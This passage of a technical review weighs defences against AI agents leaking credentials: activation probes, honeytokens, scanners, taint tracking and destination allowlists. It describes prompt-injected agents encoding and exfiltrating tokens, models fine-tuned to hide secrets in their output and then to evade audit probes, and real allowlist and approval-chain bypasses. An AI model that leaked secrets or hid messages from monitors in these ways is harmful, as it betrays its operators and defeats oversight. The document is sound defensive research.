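The 0% false-alarm rate for Qwen-7B comes from only 46 tasks, so the true rate could be as high as 7.7% at 95% confidence. The highest burst score in that test was 0.264, for an explanation of a type of login token. In the small test mentioned above, though, harmless explanations of encoding averaged 0.72, more than twice the threshold. The two results conflict if the small test also used Qwen-7B, but the paper does not name the model.

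A further test produced no false alarms in 1,489 replies across four models, which puts the rate below 0.25% with 95% confidence. The replies came from benchmarks of harmful requests and prompts that superficially resemble injections. None involved encoding, so the result is weak evidence of the false-alarm rate for an agent whose ordinary work includes Base64.

The false-alarm rate on Mistral-7B fell from 18.8% to below 5% after the researchers recalibrated the probe with 200 explanations of encoding, but they do not report how many leaks it missed afterwards. In the small test, after recalibration with 20 examples, the probe still flagged about 20% of harmless encoding tasks when it caught at least 80% of the attacks.

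### Text detectors on the same tests

The abstract of Revankar and colleagues' paper contrasts MIRAGE's AUC of 0.918 on the agent scenarios with 0.518 for "output-only detection". The 0.518 comes from different tests of a single perplexity-based text detector. The paper reports no text baseline on the 126 agent scenarios.

Other text detectors did much better when they faced the same cases as MIRAGE:

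| Test on Qwen-7B | Detector | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out encodings | MIRAGE | 0.997 |
| | Qwen-7B rereading the finished reply | 0.903 |
| | DeBERTa, a smaller language model trained as a classifier | 0.846 |
| | Classifier based on word frequencies | 0.818 |
| | Perplexity | 0.518 |
| Injected attacks | MIRAGE | 0.969 |
| | Share of characters that are digits | 0.874 |
| | Perplexity | 0.518 |

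Counting digits alone gave an AUC of 0.874 on the injected attacks, because hex, Base64 and lists of character codes contain more digits than ordinary prose. MIRAGE did better, but it beat the best text detector by about 0.09 in both tests, compared with the 0.40 reported in the abstract.

MIRAGE was more consistent across encodings than DeBERTa or the detector that reread the reply, which the averages don't show. DeBERTa's AUC fell to 0.295 on one unfamiliar encoding, and the rereading detector's fell to 0.084 on another, so in those cases both usually rated ordinary replies as more suspicious than encoded ones. MIRAGE's lowest AUC on Qwen-7B was above 0.98. The worst case matters more than the average because an attacker who can choose the encoding will choose one that the detector handles badly.

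Because of causal masking, a model rereading the same prompt and reply computes the same activations as when it wrote them, apart from rounding errors. The researchers overlook this when they argue that the gap between MIRAGE and the rereading detector proves that the signal comes from generation and is absent from the text.

The gap must therefore come from another difference between the detectors. The most likely cause is that the rereading detector processed the reply without the prompt, while MIRAGE's activations also reflected the prompt's instruction to encode. The two detectors also combined the tokens differently. A text classifier that read both the prompt and the reply would have been a fairer comparison.

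The tests also did not include a scanner that decodes text before searching it. The paper reports that regular expressions caught no leaks in which the model spread a credential out with spaces or line breaks, while MIRAGE caught 90% to 100%. But a scanner could remove the spaces and line breaks first. It could also decode most of the eight forms in the injected attacks, because they follow fixed rules. MIRAGE would therefore be most useful against ciphers and semantic encodings for which the scanner has no rule.

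### Verbatim leaks and attempts at evasion

A verbatim leak involves no encoding, so MIRAGE's burst score may miss it. None of the training examples showed a model copying a credential unchanged, and the researchers did not test an attack that asked for the exact string. They leave such leaks to output scanners.

The paper reports that no tested attacker obtained a genuinely encoded credential while keeping the burst score below the default threshold. Its summary of the adaptive-prompt tests gives 24 strategies × 8 families × 5 credentials as 120 trials, but that product is 960. According to an appendix, the 24 strategies were divided among the eight families, so there were 24 × 5 = 120 trials.

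Only six of those trials on Qwen-7B delivered the credential correctly, and three of the six were effectively verbatim leaks because the attacker had asked for an encoding that changes only certain characters, none of which appeared in the credentials. These three leaks scored above the default threshold of 0.307 but below 0.405, a stricter threshold calibrated on harmless encoding tasks. On the smaller Qwen-1.5B, two such leaks went undetected.

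These cases suggest that the burst score does not reliably detect verbatim leaks. It might do even worse when the prompt does not ask for an encoding, because these prompts still did and the model may have prepared to perform one. A split leak could be hard to detect for the same reason if each piece was an exact copy. The intent score might flag the request behind either kind of leak, but nobody has tested it on them.

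### Secrets hidden by fine-tuning

An attacker who can train a model before a company installs it doesn't need to plant instructions later. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026) studied models fine-tuned to take secrets from the prompt and encode them in fluent text. A company might run such a model on isolated machines, believing that nothing can leave them, and then publish the model's replies. An outsider who knows the encoding could then recover the secrets from those replies.

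The researchers fine-tuned versions of Llama and Ministral, two families of open models. Their code divides the vocabulary into two groups according to a private rule, and the group each token in the reply belongs to encodes one bit. A 32-token reply can therefore carry a four-letter secret, which takes 32 bits. With the researchers' new codes, an outsider could recover the whole secret from 15% to 78% of replies, depending on the model and the training method.

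An API key would be harder to steal this way. If each bit is correct 97% of the time, which is typical of these models, and the errors are independent, a 32-bit message arrives intact about 38% of the time and a 95-bit message about 6% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that tests with four-letter secrets do not show how well the method works with realistic ones.

Westphal and colleagues argue that the usual statistical tests for hidden messages are unsuitable here, because those tests look for text that differs from a model's normal output, and any fine-tuning changes the output somewhat. They prove that a model could in principle hide a lot of information without changing its output more than ordinary fine-tuning does.

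They therefore looked for the secrets in the activations. They put 1,000 known secrets into prompts unlike those used for fine-tuning and recorded the activations at four layers while the model wrote 32 tokens. They trained probes on 800 of the secrets and tested them on the other 200. They used the original models as a comparison, because any model with a secret in its context window may carry some trace of it in its activations.

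One set of probes predicted the individual bits of the hidden message. In the middle layers, the probes were about as accurate on the fine-tuned models as on the originals. At the final layer, they were right 95% to 100% of the time on most of the fine-tuned models, compared with about 60% on the originals. Westphal and colleagues report up to 33% higher accuracy on the fine-tuned models overall. They don't explain how they calculated that figure, and the final-layer results suggest a gap of 35 to 40 percentage points.

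These probes require the defender to know the attacker's code, and a defender who knew it could decode the published text directly. A second set of probes is more useful because it needs only the planted secrets. They reconstruct the model's numerical representation of the secret's letters from the activations, and cosine similarity measures how closely the reconstruction matches. In one Llama model, whose fine-tuning data also included ordinary instruction data, similarity rose from 0.18 before fine-tuning to 0.51 after.

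The researchers also scrambled the hidden bits so that nobody could recover the secret from the text. The reconstruction probes still found more of the secret in the fine-tuned models than in the originals, except in the Ministral models that had all their weights retrained. The probes can therefore detect that a secret influences a model's replies even when the replies cannot be decoded.

This method audits a model before use, whereas MIRAGE monitors individual replies. The defender needs the model's activations, a set of planted secrets and a clean copy of the original model for comparison. The study did not include models fine-tuned for harmless purposes, so it does not show how often the audit would wrongly flag them.

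Attackers can also train a model to pass the audit. In *Now You (Still) See Me*, Westphal, Douglas and colleagues (2026) report that further fine-tuning hid the signal from the probes in all five models they tested, while the models still leaked 58% to 79% of the secrets intact. They also found that a specially designed set of prompts made the signal detectable again.

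## Combining the detectors in a running agent

Each detector checks the agent at a different moment and misses different leaks, so operators can catch more attacks by running several together. Doing so also produces more false alarms, and most operators cannot run every detector.

### One turn, check by check

The agent that reads new bug reports and posts a summary to the team's chat might read a report containing planted instructions to encode the chat token and put it in a public comment. In this example, the defenders have already placed a honeytoken in the context window.

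The model processes the whole context, including the hostile report, before it writes anything. CIFT and MIRAGE's intent score can then use the activations at the end of the input. Chauhan and Revankar report that CIFT adds about 1 millisecond. If either probe raises an alarm, the software can end the turn before the agent has written any part of the token.

While the model writes, MIRAGE's burst score checks each new token for signs of encoding. Revankar and colleagues report a median time of 26.8 milliseconds per token, which probably includes the model's own computation.

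Once the model has finished writing a tool call, the scaffolding can hold it back while a scanner decodes the arguments, compares them with the stored credentials and the honeytoken, and checks whether the recipient may receive that credential. NIMBUS can add the message to the session's total. Chauhan and Revankar ran these checks only on replies in their prototype, but they recommend also running them on tool arguments before the software sends them.

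After the tool starts, a network proxy can refuse a connection to an unapproved server. If the proxy decrypts traffic, it can also search for credential values that the shell inserted after the scanner approved the call. Once the comment is public, the only remaining sign of the leak is someone using the credentials, and defenders can only limit the damage.

The early checks can prevent the whole leak, but they run before anyone knows what the agent will send or to whom. The later checks can use that information, but they leave less time to act.

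### Which leaks each detector covers

In the table below, "measured" means that a published test or a demonstrated attack shows the result. "Argued" means that the result follows from how the detector works, but none of the evidence covered so far tests it directly. "Unknown" means that neither applies.

| Detector | Verbatim | Mechanical encoding | Semantic encoding | Split | Tool-delegated encoding |
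|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output scanner | Measured: finds 46–94% | Measured: misses without decoding. Argued: catches known rules with it | Argued: misses | Measured: misses if it checks each reply alone | Measured: missed one Base64 leak |
| Honeytoken text match | Measured: catches nearly all | Argued: misses | Argued: misses | Measured: catches 3 of 50 | Argued: misses |
| Honeytoken alarm on use | Measured: works if a thief tries the key | Argued: same | Argued: same | Argued: same | Argued: same |
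| CIFT | Measured: catches most | Measured: catches most | Measured for paraphrase only | Measured: catches most fragments | Unknown |
| MIRAGE | Unknown | Measured: catches most | Measured: depends on the model | Unknown | Measured: the intent score caught 19 of the 23 attacks that the burst score missed |
| NIMBUS | Argued: misses a whole key in one reply | Argued: same | Unknown | Measured: catches 45 of 50 | Unknown |

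The measured results vary in strength. The CIFT results count prompts that sought a credential, whether or not the model complied. The scanner percentages come from code, settings files and bug reports rather than from agents. The MIRAGE paper is inconsistent about whether all 23 attacks in the last column used a tool.

The column for tool-delegated encoding has the least evidence, although an attacker who wants an intact key has good reason to have a tool encode it. Only the alarm on use works the same way for every form of leak, and it requires the thief to take a fake credential and try to use it.

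### The prototype's combined test

Chauhan and Revankar tested their combined prototype on single-turn attacks from public benchmarks and on 1,000 harmless prompts.

| System | Attacks detected | False-positive rate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter, which screens outside text | 60% | 15% | 120 ms |
| Output sanitizer | 55% | 8% | 50 ms |
| Honeytoken text match | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
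| Text match and input filter | 82% | 15% | 122 ms |
| Prototype without CIFT | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
| CIFT alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

CIFT did worse here than in its separate test, where its F1 of 0.990 implies that it caught at least 98% of attacks. Its false-positive rate was 1.5% in both tests. Detection therefore seems to depend a good deal on which attacks the test includes. The researchers do not say how many attacks were in the combined test, so we cannot calculate how uncertain the 88% is.

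Adding the other components to CIFT halved the share of missed attacks, from 12% to 6%. If the misses had been independent, the share would have fallen to about 3.5% (0.12 × 0.29). The attacks that CIFT missed were apparently harder than average for the other components to detect. For this reason, multiplying detectors' miss rates will usually underestimate the share of attacks that all of them miss.

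The 71% for the prototype without CIFT is difficult to explain. That version combines honeytokens, a text match and NIMBUS, but a honeytoken text match alone caught 30%. With the 10-bit budget from the multi-turn test, NIMBUS should add nothing in a single-turn test, because one reply cannot score high enough to trigger it. The researchers may have used a smaller budget here, or their calibrated honeytoken detector may be much better than the simple text match, but the paper does not specify which.

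### Why combined alarms add false positives

The full prototype raises an alarm if any component does (a logical OR). At fixed thresholds, this rule can only add alarms to those any single component would raise. The prototype's false-positive rate is therefore at least the highest rate among its components and at most the sum of their rates. For CIFT combined with the rest of the prototype, that range is 1.5% to 2.3%.

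The measured rate of 1.8% lies between them. If the thresholds were the same in each test, CIFT raised false alarms on 15 of the 1,000 harmless prompts and the other components on eight, with five prompts triggering both. The 0.5% rate in the paper's online abstract would be possible under this rule only if the researchers had given CIFT a stricter threshold.

Requiring both CIFT and another component to raise an alarm would lower the false-positive rate to 0.5%. But under the same assumption, it would lower the detection rate to 65%, because 0.88 + 0.71 − 0.94 = 0.65. An attacker would need to evade only one of the two.

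An operator can instead keep the OR rule and make every detector stricter, so that the combined rate stays within a limit. Each additional detector then uses part of that limit and has to catch enough new attacks to justify that share.

### Ten attacks in 100,000 turns

Suppose that an agent service handles 100,000 turns a day and that ten of them are attacks. The full prototype would catch 10 × 0.94, or about nine, and raise 99,990 × 0.018, or about 1,800, false alarms:

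| System | Attacks caught | False alarms | False alarms per attack caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output sanitizer | 5.5 | 8,000 | 1,450 |
| Prototype without CIFT | 7.1 | 800 | 110 |
| CIFT alone | 8.8 | 1,500 | 170 |
| Full prototype | 9.4 | 1,800 | 190 |

Only about 0.5% of the full prototype's alarms would be real. At five minutes each, a person would need about 150 hours to examine the day's alarms. Adding CIFT to the other components catches 2.3 more attacks and raises 1,000 more false alarms, or about 430 for each additional attack.

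Automatically blocking every suspicious turn would also disrupt harmless jobs, because agents take many turns to finish a job. At a false-alarm rate of 1.8% per turn, about 60% of harmless 50-turn jobs would trigger at least one alarm if the alarms were independent. In practice, the alarms would probably cluster in certain kinds of work, such as editing configuration files, and make the agent nearly useless for that work.

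Operators therefore need a response to most alarms that causes little disruption. The software could hold the tool call while a slower detector examines it, or continue the turn without access to any credential. Chauhan and Revankar's design similarly allows a "graduated response" to a CIFT alarm instead of ending the turn.

The honeytoken text match had a 0% false-alarm rate in the test, but its true rate could be above zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 1,000 independent prompts is (1 − *p*)^1000. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 0.3%, so the test cannot rule out rates up to 0.3%, or 300 false alarms a day in this example. The true rate is probably far lower for a long random string.

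The same uncertainty affects the other rates. Even if the service's traffic resembles the test prompts, 18 false alarms in 1,000 prompts are consistent with a true rate between about 1.1% and 2.8%, or 1,100 to 2,800 false alarms a day. A different mix of work could put the rate well outside that range.

### Who can read the activations

A company that runs an open model on its own machines can record activations and use probes. A customer who uses a closed model through an API receives text and sometimes token probabilities, but not activations. In testing, the full prototype missed 6% of attacks, but it missed 29% without CIFT, which needs activations.

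The provider of a closed model can run probes for its customers, but it usually doesn't know which strings in a customer's context are live credentials or which recipients the customer has approved. The customer knows both but cannot see the model's activations. A provider could combine the two kinds of information by letting customers mark credentials and receive probe alarms.

Customers could also run a small open model alongside the closed one and probe the open model, as Dong and colleagues did to detect injected instructions. However, they did not test whether this detects access to credentials.

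Customers can run the other detectors without the provider's help. Scanners and honeytokens need only the agent's text and tool calls. NIMBUS also works from text, although someone has to train its critic.

### Following information through the agent

Information-flow tracking is a third approach, alongside scanners and probes. In ordinary software, a tracker labels data when it enters the program, copies the label to everything the program computes from that data, and checks for labels where data leaves. A key therefore keeps its label after Base64 encoding, even though its characters change.

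This is harder with a language model, because anything it writes may depend on anything in its context. A strict tracker would have to label all the model's output as secret once a credential had entered the context, so the agent could no longer send anything. A more permissive tracker has to estimate which inputs affected each action.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) describes NeuroTaint, which makes this estimate from an agent's logs after the agent has finished. The operator lists the tools that may return hostile text ("sources") and the tools that could do harm, such as one that sends email ("sinks"). NeuroTaint connects the sources and sinks in a graph of tool calls and memory operations. It keeps the graph between sessions, so it can link a document the agent stored on Monday to a report the agent wrote on Thursday.

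For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint compares the arguments with the source text in four ways:

1. It searches for a unique marker that it appended to the source text when the agent read it.
2. It measures how much wording the two texts share.
3. It compares their meaning, using numerical representations of the texts.
4. It repeats the comparison of meaning on short sections of the source, because one hostile paragraph may have little effect on the score of a long page.

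If NeuroTaint finds no match, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would still have made the call with neutral text in the source. If not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call.

This last check could work whatever form a credential takes. In the example above, the agent would have had no reason to post the encoded token if there had been no hostile bug report. But the result is only a model's prediction about a run that never took place, and Cai and colleagues note that its confidence score is not a calibrated probability.

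### How well NeuroTaint worked

Cai and colleagues built a benchmark, TaintBench, with 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, text from a source reached a sink or influenced the agent's decision to use it. They compared NeuroTaint with FIDES, a 2025 system that enforces information-flow rules while an agent runs:

| Link between source and sink | Scenarios | Flagged by NeuroTaint | Flagged by FIDES |
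|---|---|---|---|
| Unique marker | 15 | 15 | 9 |
| Shared wording | 45 | 45 | 36 |
| Shared meaning | 85 | 75 | 40 |
| Fragments of a longer text | 15 | 15 | 6 |
| Influence on the agent's decision | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| None (harmless) | 200 | 16 | 106 |

NeuroTaint had an F1 of 0.928, and FIDES had 0.522. FIDES did no better than chance, since it flagged about the same share of real and harmless cases. The researchers attribute this to FIDES treating any path from a source to a sink as strong evidence, even if nothing harmful travelled along it.

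The comparison favours NeuroTaint because the researchers who built it also designed the benchmark around the kinds of flow it is built to detect. On InjecAgent, an established test of unsafe agent behaviour, the two systems were almost equal, with F1 scores of 0.994 and 0.993 in the basic version.

NeuroTaint's false-positive rate was 8% overall, but it flagged all 14 harmless scenarios in which the output merely covered the same topic as the source. Agents often write about the subject they have just read about, so the rate in ordinary work could be much higher.

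The test may also have understated false alarms. Cai and colleagues normally required a similarity of 0.60 to report shared meaning, but 0.95 for "safe-control policies". If that phrase refers to the harmless scenarios, the detector was stricter in the cases where any alarm would have been false.

The evidence for credentials is indirect. NeuroTaint's default sources are tools that bring in outside text, so it mainly tracks the attacker's words rather than the secret. An operator could add the tool that reads a credential file as a source, but that wouldn't cover a key in the system prompt, which doesn't come from any tool. Cai and colleagues also exclude hidden messages and look-alike characters, and NeuroTaint's comparisons of wording and meaning would probably not recognise a key in Base64.

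NeuroTaint audits a run after it ends, so it cannot stop a leak. The audit takes about a quarter of a second per run, and defenders can use its report to see which page started the attack and which tool calls the attack affected.

A second reviewer can remove most false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 examined the 203 scenarios that NeuroTaint had flagged, it rejected all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 real cases, so requiring two alarms lost few real detections here. However, the reviewer had instructions to treat the benchmark's artificial markers as sensitive data, a hint it would not have with real traffic.

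### Leaving less to detect

Developers can also reduce what an attacker gains from a successful leak. The most effective measure is to keep credentials out of the context window, because the model cannot copy or encode a key it has never read. Chauhan and Revankar do this with a separate credential store.

The credential store also has to be out of the agent's reach, since GitHub Copilot leaked credentials that it found in other processes on the same machine. A safer design puts the store on a separate machine, which adds the credential to a request only after checking that the request is going to the right service.

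A hijacked agent can still misuse a credential it cannot see. If its tools can delete bug reports, planted text may cause it to delete them. The developer should therefore give each credential the narrowest possible permissions. The agent in the example needs one token that can read bug reports in one repository and another that can post in one chat channel.

In *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, the software developer Simon Willison recommends that coding agents use credentials for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. The theft from METR shows how much such limits can matter. The attacker used about $600,000 of model access in three weeks, an average of roughly $1,200 an hour.

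A key that expired after an hour would therefore have cut the loss to about $1,200 if the attacker couldn't get the replacement. But this attacker had created their own login to the server, so they could probably have taken each new key. Short lifetimes also give little protection against a thief who uses the key immediately. When Permiso published a key, attackers tried to use it within minutes.

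After a credible alarm, the owner should revoke every credential the agent could have read, not just the one that triggered the alarm. That includes refresh tokens, since a thief can use them to obtain new access tokens. The owner also has to close the route the credentials leaked through, or the replacements may leak too.

Nobody could do this by hand for 1,800 false alarms a day. If the agent's keys are replaced automatically every hour, an operator can skip the extra replacement for most doubtful alarms and concentrate on the few with stronger evidence.

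### Approved destinations that leaked

A list of approved destinations stopped every request in *Silent Egress*, but such a list fails if an outsider can receive data at one of those destinations. Willison describes several cases:

| Product | Approved destination | Why an outsider could receive the data |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce Agentforce, 2025 | A domain that had expired | Researchers registered it themselves |
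| Google Antigravity, 2025 | A site for testing web requests | Anyone can collect requests there |
| Superhuman AI, 2026 | Google Docs | Google Forms uses the same domain and stores what it receives |
| Claude Cowork, 2026 | Anthropic's own API | An attacker can have an account there |

In each case the list named a domain that many people could use or that one of them could take over. A stricter rule would also specify the account and the operation, for example by letting the agent post only to the team's own chat channel.

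A request that contains no data can still leak information through the choice of address. Claude's web-fetching tool could open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search or found on pages it had already opened. Willison reports that the researcher Ayush Paul built a site on which the agent spelled out personal details by choosing one link after another. Paul obtained the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links it found on fetched pages.

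*CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a related flaw in Claude Code. Anthropic had approved all of Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish models, so the agent could fetch any file there without asking the user. Hugging Face counts each fetch as a download, and an attacker could use those counts to receive data from files or environment variables. The attacker first had to get hostile text into the agent's context.

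A scanner that examined each request separately would have seen an ordinary download. Defenders would have had to notice an unusual pattern of requests over the session. INCIBE lists the flaw as critical (9.1 out of 10) under version 3 of the standard severity scale, but medium (6.0) under version 4. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163.

*CVE-2026-54316*, an analysis by the cloud-security company Wiz, advises operators to check the list of pre-approved sites and monitor the agent's outgoing requests. It also recommends keeping sensitive files and environment variables away from Claude Code in automated jobs, which would have reduced the data that could leak through this channel.

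### Safe steps that add up to a leak

Wiz credits the discovery to Novee, the security company where Elad Meged works. Meged tested the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, in their default configurations, on the companies' own repositories. In the basic sequence described by Help Net Security, a bot reads a bug report in a proposed change, takes shell commands from it, gets approval to run them and posts the output in the discussion.

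Approving a command that only reads a file and posting output by default are each reasonable, but together they let a stranger choose what the agent reads and see the result. Meged argues that prompt injection only delivered the attack, and that the flaw was in later steps, which relied on earlier approvals without checking whether they still applied.

He found different versions of this flaw in the other two products. When Google's Gemini CLI ran the command, it did not enforce a restriction that the operator had configured. The flaw has the maximum severity score of 10 in Google's advisory. In OpenAI's Codex, one stage of a job could write data that a later stage treated as trusted.

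The reports differ on how many of the companies lost credentials. Help Net Security reports stolen secrets only for Anthropic's system, but *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) says that Meged stole secrets from the vendors' own repositories. According to SecurityBrief US, Anthropic found that the exposed secrets could include the job's repository token and any other secrets the workflow supplied.

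eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that all three companies have released mitigations. Google changed how its tool decides what to trust when no person is present. Meged says he learned from each of Anthropic's fixes where to look next. Novee builds agents for security testing, so it benefits from attention to such flaws, but GitHub Copilot leaked credentials in a similar way, through a commit it had permission to make.

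Meged recommends checking again when a later step uses the output. The check at the publishing step would need a record that a stranger had suggested the command and that the command could read secrets. An information-flow tracker keeps such a record, but it would have to run during the job, which NeuroTaint does not.

A scanner that runs just before publication would catch exact tokens and the encodings it can decode. To stop other forms, the software could require a person's approval before it publishes the output of any command that came from outside text. The person would be asked far less often than if every command needed approval, but would have to judge where the output came from, because an encoded credential may look harmless.
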